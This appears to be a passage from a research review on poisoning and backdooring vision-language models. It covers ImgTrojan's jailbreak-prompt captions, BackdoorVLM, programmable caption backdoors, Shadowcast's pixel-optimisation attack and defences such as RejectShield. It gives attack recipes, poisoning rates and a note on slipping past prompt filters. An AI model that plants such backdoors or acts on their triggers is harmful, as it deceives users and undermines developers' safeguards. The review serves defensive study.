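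Another test used four versions of the same 100 instructions, which the original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time. After fine-tuning on each version, the average harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. All four versions had the same harmless answers, so memorised answers cannot explain why the scores rose.

The attack success rates somewhat overstate the danger. With 1,000 rewritten examples, the rate reached 94% but the average harm score was only 2.47, so many responses that were not refusals gave limited help.

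These results suggest that the trigger's position, as well as the refusals in the training data, may have helped Souly and colleagues' model stay safe without its trigger. The trigger always followed the dangerous question, like the keywords at the end of an instruction, so the model could learn to comply after that phrase and still refuse when it was absent.

### Using memorised facts in a new way

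Memorisation can also support generalisation. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, had a small model memorise 100 invented facts for each of several relations, such as who is whose mother. A meaningless token first replaced the relation, so the model learned which two people were paired but not how they were related. They then trained it for one epoch on ordinary questions about half of the pairs. Its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 76%, compared with an average of 36% after memorisation alone.

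In a test on who wrote invented books, more memorisation led to better generalisation. When the model was later asked questions worded in new ways, its accuracy was 35% after three epochs of memorisation, 89% after six and 98% after ten. It could already recite all the facts after six epochs, so the extra repetition improved generalisation without teaching it any new facts.

The same process can turn harmless facts into harmful claims. In one experiment, a model memorised 100 statements, each naming one person as another's mother. The researchers then trained it on malicious versions of 50 of them, which claimed that the mother abused her child. When they asked whom the other 50 mothers were abusing, the model named their children, although nothing in the training data had accused these women. It also still answered the original question about motherhood correctly, which would make the tampering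 hard to notice.

The names were invented, so the model had to use its memory to find the right child. It also had to apply the accusation to pairs for which it had never learned one. But some of this may have been indiscriminate recall, because after training on harmless questions, 26% of the model's answers to unrelated questions also contained the memorised partner.

Wu and colleagues also trained the model on false versions of real facts, such as the wrong capital for a country, which is closer to the agency's problem. Among facts the original model had already learned, the retrained model gave only the false answer for 29% and only the true answer for 12%. For 37%, it gave both across different wordings of the question, and for the rest it gave neither. A captioning model that had already learned the politician's real name might likewise retain it and still give the false one to some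 users.

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that out-of-context reasoning, in which a model works out implications by associating concepts, causes both useful generalisation from new facts and false conclusions drawn from them. If this is right, it may be hard to prevent the false conclusions without also losing some of the useful generalisation.

### What memorisation explains

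Memorisation best explains outputs that are both arbitrary and present in the planted data, such as an invented trigger that a model writes out unprompted, or a fixed hostile sentence. It also best explains the agency's false name, as long as the model doesn't start misnaming other politicians.

A backdoor that unlocks dangerous answers depends only partly on memorisation. The model has to memorise the link between the trigger and compliance, because a made-up phrase gives no hint of what it should do. Its answers to new questions must come from knowledge it already had. In Wu and colleagues' accusations against the other mothers, the model uses memorised answers in a general way. Over-memorisation in vision-language models also combines memorisation with a general rule.

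Memorised examples do not explain emergent misalignment, inductive backdoors or the loss of refusals through harmless data. The models may well have memorised some of their training examples, but the harmful behaviour appeared on topics, or in response to triggers, that those examples didn't cover. So even if a developer finds that a model cannot recite any of its fine-tuning data, they still need to test how it behaves on requests unrelated to that data.

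## How can a captioned picture in the training data unlock harmful answers?

When a chatbot answers a follow-up question, its earlier answers are part of the prompt. If it has memorised a text that weakens refusals and writes that text out in one answer, the text can therefore influence the next. Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used this to attack VLMs in *ImgTrojan*. They replaced the captions of ordinary pictures in a fine-tuning dataset with jailbreak prompts, which are texts written to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

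### From a picture to a text to an answer

In each poisoned pair, the prompt is the picture with a request to describe it, and the desired answer is the jailbreak prompt. The pairs contain no dangerous questions or answers, so any dangerous instructions the model later gives must draw on earlier training, as with the "Sure" backdoors.

The main test has two turns. First, the attacker submits a poisoned picture and asks for a description, and the model responds with the jailbreak prompt. Then the attacker asks a harmful question, which follows the jailbreak prompt in the conversation. The attacker never types that prompt, so a filter that searches users' messages for known jailbreak prompts would miss it. In a one-turn version, the attacker submits the picture and the harmful question together.

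Tao and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on 9,198 pictures with detailed descriptions, leaving the image encoder frozen. They tested two popular jailbreak prompts from a public website. In the role-reversal prompt, the user tells the model to play a character that behaves in the opposite way to the model. In the fiction prompt, the user asks for a detailed answer from a fictional character's point of view. They used ChatGPT to judge which answers were harmful.

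| Test | Role-reversal prompt | Fiction prompt | No jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 poisoned pictures | 83.5% | 28.1% | – |
| 9 poisoned pictures | 61.4% | 0.0% | – |
| 5 poisoned pictures | 62.5% | 8.3% | – |
| 1 poisoned picture | 60.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Model fine-tuned on clean captions | – | – | 8.8% |
| Original model, question only | – | – | 21.6% |
| Original model, adversarial image | – | – | 20.0% |
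| Original model, image of the written prompt | 20.2% | 18.6% | – |
| Original model, typed prompt | 48.6% | 69.2% | – |

The model fine-tuned on clean captions is the fairest comparison, since caption training alone made harmful answers less common. One training picture captioned with the role-reversal prompt raised the attack success rate from that model's 8.8% to 60.0%. An adversarial image, whose pixels an attacker has optimised to weaken refusals, reached 20.0% on the original model. The poisoning was also hard to notice, since the model trained with 92 poisoned pictures scored 44.6 on ordinary visual questions, compared with 43.9 for the clean one.

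Both jailbreak prompts were popular online, so the model may already have learned them in pretraining. Fine-tuning would then only have had to link one of them to the picture, which could explain why one picture is enough even though verbatim memorisation usually takes repetition.

### How far the success rates can be trusted

ImgTrojan understates its poisoning rates by a factor of 100 in its dataset summary. It gives 92 pictures as 0.01% of the data and one picture as 0.0001%, but 92 of 9,198 is 1%, and one is about 0.01%. The figures would be correct without the percent signs, which are probably a mistake. The number of pictures is therefore a better measure for comparing ImgTrojan with other attacks.

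The success rates also apply only to harmful questions that at least one of the comparison attacks could get an unpoisoned model to answer. Tao and colleagues removed the rest before the experiment.

The choice of judge matters too. Tao and colleagues had a second model, Llama Guard, label the same answers to the role-reversal attack:

| Poisoned pictures | ChatGPT as judge | Llama Guard as judge |
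|---|---|---|
| 92 | 83.5% | 44.6% |
| 9 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 80.0% |

A single poisoned picture has a large effect according to both ChatGPT's and Llama Guard's ratings. Without an attack, Llama Guard rated only 0.9% of the original model's answers as harmful. The ratings don't consistently show that more pictures help, since the attack works best with the most poisoned pictures according to ChatGPT but with only one according to Llama Guard.

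Finally, the attacker submits the exact pictures from the training data. With one poisoned picture, the whole result depends on that picture and does not show whether a different photograph of the same scene would work.

### Does the model act on the text it recalls?

The attack weakens when the model has no chance to write out the recalled text, as expected if that text causes the harmful answers. With 92 poisoned pictures, the one-turn version reduced the success rate from 83.5% to 20.3% for the role-reversal prompt and from 28.1% to 0.4% for the fiction prompt.

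Another experiment supports the same explanation. Tao and colleagues typed the jailbreak prompts into the poisoned models instead of using the pictures. In the model poisoned with the role-reversal prompt, the typed prompt succeeded 81.2% of the time and the pictures 83.5%. In the model poisoned with the fiction prompt, the rates were 22.4% and 28.1%. A poisoned picture therefore worked about as well as the text linked to it.

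These results may also explain why the fiction prompt was the stronger of the two when typed into the original model, but by far the weaker when the model had to recall it from a picture. Tao and colleagues had expected pictures to work no better than typed prompts. They attribute the higher rate for the role-reversal pictures to interactions between images and text, which they leave for further study.

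A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning changed how the model responds to each prompt. When typed in, the role-reversal prompt worked 48.6% of the time in the original model, 81.2% in the model trained to produce it, and 14.0% in the model trained to produce the fiction prompt. The fiction prompt worked 69.2% of the time in the original model, 22.4% in the model trained to produce it, and 12.2% in the model trained to produce the role-reversal prompt. Caption training may have weakened both prompts, while training on a particular prompt offset some or all of that loss. Typing each prompt into the model fine-tuned on clean captions would test this. Memorising a jailbreak prompt is not enough to make a model unsafe, because the prompt must still work after fine-tuning.

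The attack was weaker on Qwen-VL-Chat, another VLM. Tao and colleagues chose questions that this model always answered when they typed the jailbreak prompt. At their highest poisoning rate, the pictures produced harmful answers to only 30.1% of these questions for the fiction prompt and 23.1% for the role-reversal prompt, compared with 11.3% when they asked the questions directly. Tao and colleagues suggest that Qwen's chat format, which marks who wrote each message, helps the model distinguish a jailbreak prompt in its own answer from one typed by a user. Qwen may also have recalled the prompts less reliably.

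### Where in the model the effect sits

To locate the effect, Tao and colleagues repeated the attack with 92 poisoned pictures but trained only one part of LLaVA at a time.

| Part trained | Role-reversal prompt | Fiction prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| First four layers of the language model | 44.7% | 14.3% |
| Middle four layers | 65.2% | 62.7% |
| Last four layers | 44.9% | 31.6% |
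| Connector and whole language model | 83.5% | 28.1% |

They conclude that the attack depends mainly on the middle and last layers of the language model. The middle layers stand out for both prompts, but for the role-reversal prompt the last layers did no better than the first layers. The experiment also shows only which parts can learn the attack on their own. A model whose layers are all trained together might store it elsewhere.

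The weak result for the connector does not apply to every backdoor. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, trained only the connector of LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 examples, and the model learned to produce a fixed phrase whenever a picture contained a trigger. They compared the changes in the connector's weights with those from clean training. Most of the main directions of change were nearly the same, but one was almost at right angles to any direction from clean training. Removing the change along that direction reduced the attack success rate to 0%. Keeping only that direction restored little of the attack, so the backdoor also relied on what the connector had learned from the ordinary task.

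ImgTrojan would demand more of the connector than an attack that produces a fixed phrase. The connector would have to make an unchanged language model write a long text in response to 92 unrelated pictures, whereas for a fixed phrase it only has to turn one type of visual mark into a signal that makes the language model produce a few words.

Pictures can also activate a backdoor in the language model when no pictures were used to plant it. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with VLMs that had a text-triggered backdoor. They altered pictures so that the encoder and connector would produce vectors close to the trigger word's vector, and these pictures activated the backdoor without the word. Pictures may therefore still be able to activate a backdoor if the image encoder is frozen during fine-tuning, although this attacker needs the model's weights to design them.

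### What later clean training removes

Tao and colleagues also trained the models with 92 poisoned pictures on 10,000 clean instruction examples.

| Test | Before clean training | After clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Role-reversal prompt, two turns | 83.5% | 20.3% |
| Role-reversal prompt, one turn | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| Fiction prompt, two turns | 28.1% | 39.6% |
| Fiction prompt, one turn | 0.4% | 28.4% |

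They conclude that the attack is hard to erase, since its success rate stayed the same or rose in three of the four tests. But in the fourth, which was their strongest result, the rate fell by three quarters to 20.3%. The original LLaVA reached 21.6% without any attack, so clean training may have completely removed the effect of the role-reversal pictures.

The increases for the fiction prompt are also weak evidence that the attack survived. Tao and colleagues suggest that instruction training makes the model more conversational and less likely to refuse. If so, part of the increase would have occurred without poisoning, just as harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Training an unpoisoned model on the same 10,000 examples would show how much of the increase is due to instruction training alone.

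Yang and colleagues found stronger evidence that their fixed phrases persisted. After further fine-tuning on clean data, the weight change along the backdoor's direction kept at least 93% of its squared size, perhaps because the clean pictures lacked the trigger.

### Text triggers and image triggers

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of twelve attack methods, compares whole-picture triggers like ImgTrojan's with words and smaller visual marks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers fine-tuned each model for two epochs on 20,000 clean examples plus about 200 poisoned ones, or roughly 1%. They planted five kinds of harmful behaviour:

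- targeted refusal, where the model turns down an ordinary request with a fixed sentence;
- malicious injection, where it adds a fixed sentence to a normal answer;
- jailbreak, where it answers a dangerous request;
- concept substitution, where it calls one thing another, in this case a car a banana;
- perceptual hijack, where it describes a picture chosen by the attacker, in this case the *Mona Lisa*, instead of the one the user submitted.

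The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA. The patch is a small square of visual noise, and the overlay is a faint second image across the whole picture. The researchers also tested the patch with about 1,000 poisoned examples, or 5%.

| Behaviour | One word, 1% | Overlay, 1% | Patch, 1% | Patch, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 100.0% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Malicious injection | 100.0% | 93.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
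| Jailbreak | 99.7% | 95.4% | 32.3% | 99.7% |
| Concept substitution | 73.0% | 70.2% | 17.1% | 71.7% |
| Perceptual hijack | 98.4% | 93.8% | 0.6% | 65.4% |

The 32.3% figure for the patch overstates its effect, because the same model answered 26.1% of dangerous requests without the patch. The overlay was also less reliable in Qwen, where its success rates ranged from 29.9% to 72.2%. The number and share of poisoned examples both rose between the two patch columns, so we can't tell from the results which mattered.

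When the poisoned examples contained both a word and a patch, the models relied almost entirely on the word. In LLaVA, the word alone activated the jailbreak backdoor 99.9% of the time, and the patch alone never did. The same may be true of other successful attacks on VLMs. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues report 97% success with 0.2% poisoned data, the same share as the picture agency's forty false captions. Their attack combines symbols in the text with a mark in the picture. The BackdoorVLM team tested a simplified version on LLaVA. For the four behaviours other than concept substitution, the symbols alone succeeded at least 97.6% of the time, and the mark alone at most 1.5%. The agency's users submit only photographs, so results for image triggers are more relevant to it.

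BackdoorVLM also includes a version of ImgTrojan, with a jailbreak success rate of 99.7% in LLaVA and 100% in Qwen. This version trains the model to answer dangerous requests directly when they come with one particular picture, rather than to recall a jailbreak prompt, so the figures don't show that Tao and colleagues' attack has become more powerful. BackdoorVLM also counts any answer that begins with a fixed phrase of agreement as a success, but Tan and colleagues found with GPT-3.5-Turbo that a model can learn to begin with a word of agreement without then giving a harmful answer.

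However, the benchmark shows that a jailbreak backdoor can be in the image encoder instead of the language model. With the patch at 5%, training only the image encoder gave a jailbreak success rate of 97.1%, the same as training only the language model. Perceptual hijack, by contrast, worked better in the encoder (85.6%, against 45.7% in the language model), and concept substitution worked better in the language model (64.0%, against 41.4% in the encoder).

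### Fixed outputs and learned rules

Many VLM backdoors make the model recall content that the attacker chose before training. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025), the trigger can be an ordinary visual concept, so the backdoor works on unaltered pictures, but the output is still a preset phrase. *MTAttack* (2025) plants several triggers at once, each with its own preset target.

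Fixed outputs make an attack easier to detect. Tran and Nguyen (*Phantasia*, 2026) adapted a filter that removes words that don't fit the rest of a sentence. It reduced the success rates of two attacks that insert a fixed phrase, one from 98.2% to 1.8% and the other from 93.2% to 2.9%. The filter would not detect the agency's false name as easily, since a politician's name fits naturally into a caption.

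Some newer attacks let the attacker choose the output after training. *IAG* (2025) generates a different trigger for each target, so that a model asked to locate one object in a picture locates another. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues extended this idea to whole captions with what they call a programmable backdoor. They pasted a small picture into the corner of each poisoned image and replaced the image's caption with a description of the small picture. Because the small pictures varied, the model could learn a general rule of describing whatever small picture appears in the corner instead of the main image. To produce a new false caption, the attacker only needs a small picture that matches it.

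A visible picture in the corner would reveal the attack, so Lin and colleagues also created faint patterns that an image encoder represents in much the same way as the small picture. They compared their attack with earlier ones, using trigger-caption pairs both from the poisoned data and from outside it. They counted a caption as a success if its meaning was close enough to the target.

| Attack | Pairs in the poisoned data | New pairs |
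|---|---|---|
| *MTAttack* | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| *IAG*, better of two versions | 98.0% | 49.7% |
| Lin and colleagues, visible picture | 97.3% | 92.0% |
| Lin and colleagues, faint pattern | 90.6% | 86.0% |

The 0% for MTAttack comes from one held-out pair, but a model that has stored fixed links between triggers and outputs would be expected to fail on new pairs. The faint patterns give the best evidence of a learned rule. Memorised captions cannot explain an 86% success rate on new pairs, and a clean model described the content behind the faint patterns only 1.7% of the time. It described the small pictures 43.3% of the time, simply because they were visible.

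Tran and Nguyen's own attack, which they call context-adaptive, also avoids fixed text. When a picture contains the trigger, a pattern of faint noise, the model ignores the user's question and always answers the same hidden question about the picture, so its answer changes with the picture. The model has to store the link between the noise and the hidden question, but it uses its ordinary visual abilities to work out the answer.

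The attacker here publishes the model and controls its training. They first train a teacher model to answer the hidden question, then train the victim model to give the same answers when users ask something else, while also matching the teacher's attention and word probabilities. This procedure added little. On one set of visual questions, it succeeded 73.1% of the time, compared with 72.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples, so someone who can only contribute training data might be able to plant a similar backdoor. The hidden questions in these main tests were harmless, such as which colours are most prominent, so the results show that an attacker can redirect the model's answers but not that the model would give dangerous ones.

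## Do altered pixels or memorised concepts make visual poisoning work?

The planted captions in Shadowcast, a clean-label attack by Xu and colleagues, are true, yet a model trained on them applies the name in the captions to a different person. Xu and colleagues attribute this error to small changes in the images' pixels. Ho and colleagues argue that the pixels matter much less and that the main cause is the model's over-memorisation of the name in the captions. A developer with a suspicious dataset needs to know which explanation is right, because cleaning the images only helps if the altered pixels cause the error.

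### How Shadowcast makes a poisoned pair

The attacker chooses an original concept, which users will show the model, and a destination concept, which the model should mistake it for. In the main example these are Donald Trump and Joe Biden. The attacker takes a photograph of Biden, x_d, and one of Trump, x_o, and searches for a new image, x_p, that solves

minimise ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂, subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖∞ ≤ 8/255

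F is the image encoder, so the first expression is the distance between the vectors for the new image and the vectors for the Trump photograph. The condition keeps the new image close to the Biden photograph: on a scale from 0 to 255, no colour value may change by more than 8. A person still sees Biden, but the encoder produces vectors close to those for the Trump photograph.

The search takes 2,000 small steps. Each step changes the pixels in the direction that reduces the distance, then brings any value past the limit back within it. The search took 86 seconds per picture on one graphics card, so an attacker could prepare fifty pictures in a little over an hour.

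LLaVA-1.5 produces the text by describing the Biden photograph, and GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrites the description so that it mentions Biden. Xu and colleagues added the rewriting because a plain description may leave out the destination concept, which can make the attack much weaker.

The victim's image encoder stays frozen during fine-tuning, so the altered pictures keep their Trump-like vectors. The language model learns to write "Joe Biden" when it receives such vectors, and an ordinary photograph of Trump produces similar ones. The attacker needs access only to the encoder, not the rest of the model, to make the pictures.

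The update rule for a model's last layer, w + η(1 − p)h, suggests why altered pixels should help. Suppose the model gives Biden's name a probability p of 0.9 for an unaltered photograph of him and 0.05 for an altered one. Then 1 − p, which scales the upward push on the name, is 0.1 for the unaltered photograph and 0.95 for the altered one. The altered picture's vector h is also closer to the vector for a new photograph of Trump, so more of the push carries over to that photograph. The pushes would differ less in size if the model seldom named people in its descriptions, since Biden's name would then be improbable for both pictures.

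### What the attack achieved

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA on 3,500 clean pictures paired with detailed descriptions, plus between 5 and 200 poisoned pairs. They trained for one epoch in batches of 128, which took about 28 updates, so the model trained on each poisoned pair only once. For each of four tasks, they tested it on 200 new pictures of the original concept.

| Original concept | Destination concept | Planted behaviour |
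|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Joe Biden | wrong name |
| Check-engine light | Low-fuel light | wrong name |
| Hamburger and fries | Healthy food | misleading argument |
| Children playing video games | Activities good for physical health | misleading argument |

In the first two tasks, an answer counted as a success if it mentioned the destination concept but not the original one. The success rate passed 60% with 30 poisoned pairs, which made up less than 1% of the data. With more than 50 pairs, it passed 95% for Trump and 80% for the warning light. The poisoned models scored about the same as a model trained on clean data on VizWiz and GQA, two general visual question-answering benchmarks.

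For the other two tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether an answer presented the food or the activity as healthy, and it agreed with human raters 99% of the time. A model fine-tuned only on the clean pairs already described video games as good for physical health for about half of the test pictures, so a success rate of 90% on this task would be a rise of only about 40 percentage points.

### The case for memorised concepts

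Ho and colleagues attribute the attack's success mainly to the captions. Fifty captions name Joe Biden, and in their explanation the model over-memorises the name and applies it to Trump as well. The summary on the paper's project page says that over-memorisation "significantly amplifies" the vulnerability, which could be true even if the attack needs altered pixels. The abstract on the same page makes a stronger claim, calling over-memorisation the dominant driver and saying that the finding overturns the original explanation. If the abstract is right, the attack should largely work with unaltered photographs.

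Some answers that Xu and colleagues print look like over-memorisation. Their poisoned model gave the same sentence for two photographs of Trump, calling him the current US president Joe Biden and mentioning his suit and tie. One of the planted captions contains all of these details. When they showed the model a hamburger and fries and asked if the food was healthy, it described fresh vegetables, including broccoli. But if the model had learned from the altered pictures to treat hamburgers as healthy meals, its wording would probably still have come from the captions, so these answers don't settle whether altered pixels or memorised concepts made the poisoning work.

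Existing defences rely on purification, and Ho and colleagues use their explanation to account for its failure. If the agency purifies its training photographs and removes every hidden change, it still has an ordinary photograph of Biden with a caption that names him. This pair is now harmless if the altered pixels caused the attack, but if the repeated name caused it, purification has left the cause in place.

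This argument depends on whether the purifier removed the changes. Purification can work well on images altered at inference time. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) tested its method, DiffCAP, on images designed to make MiniGPT-4 answer harmful requests. The changes could be as large as 16/255, twice Shadowcast's limit, and purification returned the model's behaviour on 40 harmful prompts to about its usual level.

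The agency would need a different check, because poisoned pictures harm the model during training. It could measure whether the encoder gives each purified picture nearly the same vectors as the original photograph of Biden. If the vectors nearly matched and the attack still worked, the altered pixels could hardly be the cause. If the vectors remained close to Trump's, the purifier would have failed to undo the change, and that failure would not be evidence for or against memorisation.

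*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* proposes another reason why cleaning pixels may not be enough. It reports that a visual trigger changes a model's answer by abnormally shifting attention between picture and text, not through low-level visual patterns. This finding may not apply to Shadowcast, whose victims submit ordinary pictures without a trigger.

### An experiment that could separate the two explanations

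The most useful comparison is between fifty altered photographs of Biden and the same fifty photographs unaltered, with identical captions. A full test would also vary the captions, which gives four fine-tuned models:

| | Captions name Biden | Same captions without his name |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels altered to resemble Trump to the encoder | A | B |
| Pixels unaltered | C | D |

If each letter stands for the share of new Trump photographs that the model labels "Biden", then A − C is the effect of the altered pixels when the captions name Biden, and C − D is the effect of the name alone. A should be high and C close to D if the pixels drive the attack, whereas C should be nearly as high as A if over-memorisation drives it. Model B tests whether the altered pictures produce the "Biden" label without his name in the captions. They might damage the model's ability to recognise Trump, but there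 is little reason to expect the damaged model to choose Biden in particular.

Each model should also answer questions about other politicians and about pictures with no people in them. A model that has learned to connect Trump-like vectors with Biden's name should make most of its errors on photographs of Trump, while one that repeats a memorised name too freely should also call other politicians Biden. General benchmarks could miss this overuse of the name, because a model that called every man at a podium Joe Biden might still answer questions about everyday objects correctly. Ho and colleagues discuss evaluations that test for "concept replay", which is close to what this part of the experiment would measure.

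Xu and colleagues report a result for A. Their model trained on the 3,500 clean pairs alone is close to D, but its data lacked the fifty added photographs. Comparing the two models can't separate the effect of the pixels from the effect of the name, because the poisoned data introduced both. Ho and colleagues' conclusion implies a high rate for C, but their project page gives no rate for that condition.

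### The nearest independent test

Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, come closest to filling in C. They used Shadowcast's photographs of Biden and Trump and the same limit of 8/255, but a different kind of training, direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, each example has a better answer, y⁺, and a worse one, y⁻. The loss for one example is

L = −log σ(βm), where m = log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]

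π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability from a fixed reference model (here the model as it was before training), β sets the scale, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. For a poisoned photograph of Biden, the better answer names Biden and the worse one names Trump, so a human checker would find nothing wrong with the pair.

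Jian and Yang optimise the pixels for their effect on training, not to match Trump's vectors. They want training on the poisoned pair to change the weights in the direction that would make the model prefer "Biden" for real photographs of Trump. Al Mamun and colleagues used the same idea when they optimised strings of tokens to make decoys more effective. This approach requires the weights of the whole initial model, which is more access than Shadowcast needs.

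The experiments compared several kinds of training data on the two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. One task involved faces, and the others were to make the model call red cars blue and red traffic lights green. Poisoned pairs made up 2% of the data for faces and traffic lights and 5% for cars.

| Poisoned data | Trump called Biden | Red car called blue | Red light called green |
|---|---|---|---|
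| None | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| True answers, random noise in the pictures | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| True answers, pixels altered by feature matching, as in Shadowcast | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| True answers, pixels optimised by Jian and Yang's method | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Answers swapped, pictures unaltered | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

The row with random noise stands in for C, since its pictures were changed within the same limit but not in a way that steers the model towards the attacker's goal. Training rewarded "Biden" and penalised "Trump" in these examples too, but the model almost never misnamed Trump. For this task, the name alone added 2.5 percentage points, and optimised pixels added another 77.3. Jian and Yang also selected the poisoned pairs they expected to have the most effect, but selection explains little of the difference, since success was still 74.2% with optimised pixels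 and randomly selected pairs.

These results count against a strong version of the over-memorisation claim, but they come from a setting where a model may have less to memorise. Jian and Yang took the answers in their pairs from the original model's own output, so it was already likely to answer "Biden" when shown Biden. Shadowcast's captions emphasise the destination concept more than the model would have by itself. DPO also rewards only the gap between two answers, while supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the planted text. A model might therefore over-memorise the name in supervised fine-tuning but not in DPO.

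Feature matching also did badly, at 12.5% compared with more than 95% in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Jian and Yang suggest that preference training depends on finer differences in meaning than those between the class labels for which feature matching was designed. The two teams also used different models and training data, so the lower figure doesn't show that Shadowcast's pixel changes were unimportant in the original experiment.

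The last row of the table is closer to the agency's situation, where the captions are false and the attacker doesn't have to alter any pixels. Hidden pixel changes are useful to the attacker when someone checks whether the captions are true.

Jian and Yang's work also matters because it comes from a separate group. *Shadowcast* and *Memory Makes The Poison* share an author, Furong Huang of the University of Maryland. Her involvement makes it less likely that the later team misunderstood the original attack, but it also means their result is not an independent replication. Jian and Yang's result is not strictly a replication either, because they changed the model and the training method. A direct replication would repeat Shadowcast's supervised fine-tuning and add the unaltered photographs as a control.

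### Evidence from compression, cropping and other encoders

Shadowcast's robustness tests offer some indirect evidence, because they change the images or how the attacker makes them, while the captions still name the same concepts. If only the names mattered, these changes should have had little effect.

Xu and colleagues compressed every training picture as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, and the attack remained effective on three of the four tasks. When they made new poisoned pictures using a search that included an approximation of JPEG compression, success increased in most cases. They also tested randomly resizing and cropping pictures during training. The attack worked on all four tasks, and worked better when the attacker had prepared the pictures for the same resizing and cropping.

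In both tests, better-prepared pixels made the attack more successful, so the pixels must contribute something. But the attack also survived when the attacker had made no such preparations. The hidden changes may have withstood compression and cropping anyway, or the captions may have kept the attack working after the changes were lost. Compressing the pictures and then measuring the distance between their vectors and Trump's would help to distinguish these explanations.

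The transfer experiments are clearer evidence that the poisoning works through the altered pixels. Xu and colleagues made poisoned pictures with the image encoders of two other VLMs, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and used them to attack LLaVA-1.5. The attack still worked but was generally weaker, as one would expect if the changes fooled LLaVA's encoder less than the encoder they were made for.

Attack success rose steadily with the number of poisoned pairs in every transfer test except one, in which images made with MiniGPT-v2 were meant to make junk food look healthy. Each added pair in that test also added a caption praising healthy food, so if the captions were the dominant cause, success should have kept rising even when the hidden pixel changes transferred badly. But a single exception is weak evidence, and the over-memorisation account may fit some concepts better than others. A model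 can repeat a politician's name under any portrait, whereas calling a hamburger healthy contradicts its earlier training on food.

None of these tests measures how much of Shadowcast's success would remain with unaltered pictures. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time with well-made pixel changes and 50% with ones that transfer badly, the pixel changes account for at least 40 percentage points. The other 50 could come from the captions, from the remaining effect of the badly transferred changes, or from a tendency the clean model already had.

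### Does RejectShield work by reducing memorisation?

Ho and colleagues also used their explanation to design a defence, RejectShield, which they describe as rejection-based and intended to disrupt memorisation. If it reduces memorisation and the attack then fails, that would suggest the attack needs memorisation. In tests across eight settings that varied the attack, its goal, the model family and the attacker's access, RejectShield reduced attack success by up to 99% while largely preserving normal performance. If the 99% is a relative reduction, a success rate of 95% would fall to about 1%.

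What this proves depends on what RejectShield rejects, which the project page does not specify. If it rejects suspicious training examples, it removes each altered picture along with its caption, so Shadowcast would fail whether it works through altered pixels or memorised concepts.

RejectShield might instead add examples that teach the model to reject a false suggestion, such as answering "no" when asked whether a photograph shows Biden. If these examples included photographs of Trump, they would correct the planted error directly, whatever had caused it, much as questions answered in English weakened Souly and colleagues' German backdoor. Using only photographs of landscapes or unrelated people would be a better test of Ho and colleagues' explanation. These would discourage the model from repeating Biden's name everywhere, but would not correct what it had learned about Trump-like vectors.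 If the attack still disappeared, the explanation would have much better support.

Rejection examples could also make a model more reluctant to answer in general. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025) fine-tuned VLMs on harmless instructions and replaced some of the answers with simple refusals. The models became significantly safer, although the data contained no malicious requests. Those experiments concerned safety, not wrong names, but they show that refusals can change a model's behaviour well beyond its training examples.

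A model could appear to have recovered from an attack like Shadowcast just because it had become less likely to identify people. An answer counts as a successful attack only if it names Biden, so a model that declined to identify anyone would score 0% even if it still strongly associated Trump's face with Biden's name. VizWiz and GQA might not reveal the problem, because they mostly don't require naming politicians.

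According to the project page, RejectShield consistently brings the attack's success rate close to zero. If that result covers the video-game task, it would be a warning sign, because the clean model already gave the target answer about half the time. A defence that only undid the poisoning should return the rate to roughly 50%. A rate near zero would mean that the defence had also changed answers the clean model would have given about video games, or had stopped the model from answering.

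Researchers could check for this by reporting how often the defended model names Trump correctly and how often it refuses. They could also compare the model's probabilities for "Trump" and "Biden" as answers, whether or not it writes either name. If Biden remained more probable, the planted link would still be there. They could also fine-tune a poisoned model on the same number of refusals about unrelated matters. If this stopped the attack as effectively as RejectShield did, RejectShield's success would be weak evidence that memorisation of the planted concept caused the attack.

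## Do vision-language models memorise more than text-only models?

Ho and colleagues blame over-memorisation for visual poisoning. They also claim that multimodal data make memorisation worse, and that this is a safety problem for multimodal models in particular. If they are right, the picture agency should worry more about forty planted captions among its photographs than about forty planted answers in a text-only dataset of the same size.

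Their project page presents a comparison of VLMs with language models as evidence, but its text does not specify the models, data, measure or size of the gap. The results of other relevant experiments conflict.

The claim also has two parts that need different tests. The first is that the same model memorises more from examples with pictures than from examples without, which can be tested with one VLM and two datasets. The second is that a VLM memorises more than a text-only model, perhaps even from plain text. Testing this requires two models and one text-only dataset.

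### What a fair comparison must hold constant

Comparisons between VLMs and text-only models depend heavily on the underlying language models. Larger models usually memorise more, so a VLM could easily memorise more than a text-only model a tenth of its size for reasons unrelated to images. The natural comparison for a VLM is the language model its developers started from, although the two still differ because visual instruction tuning has changed the VLM's copy.

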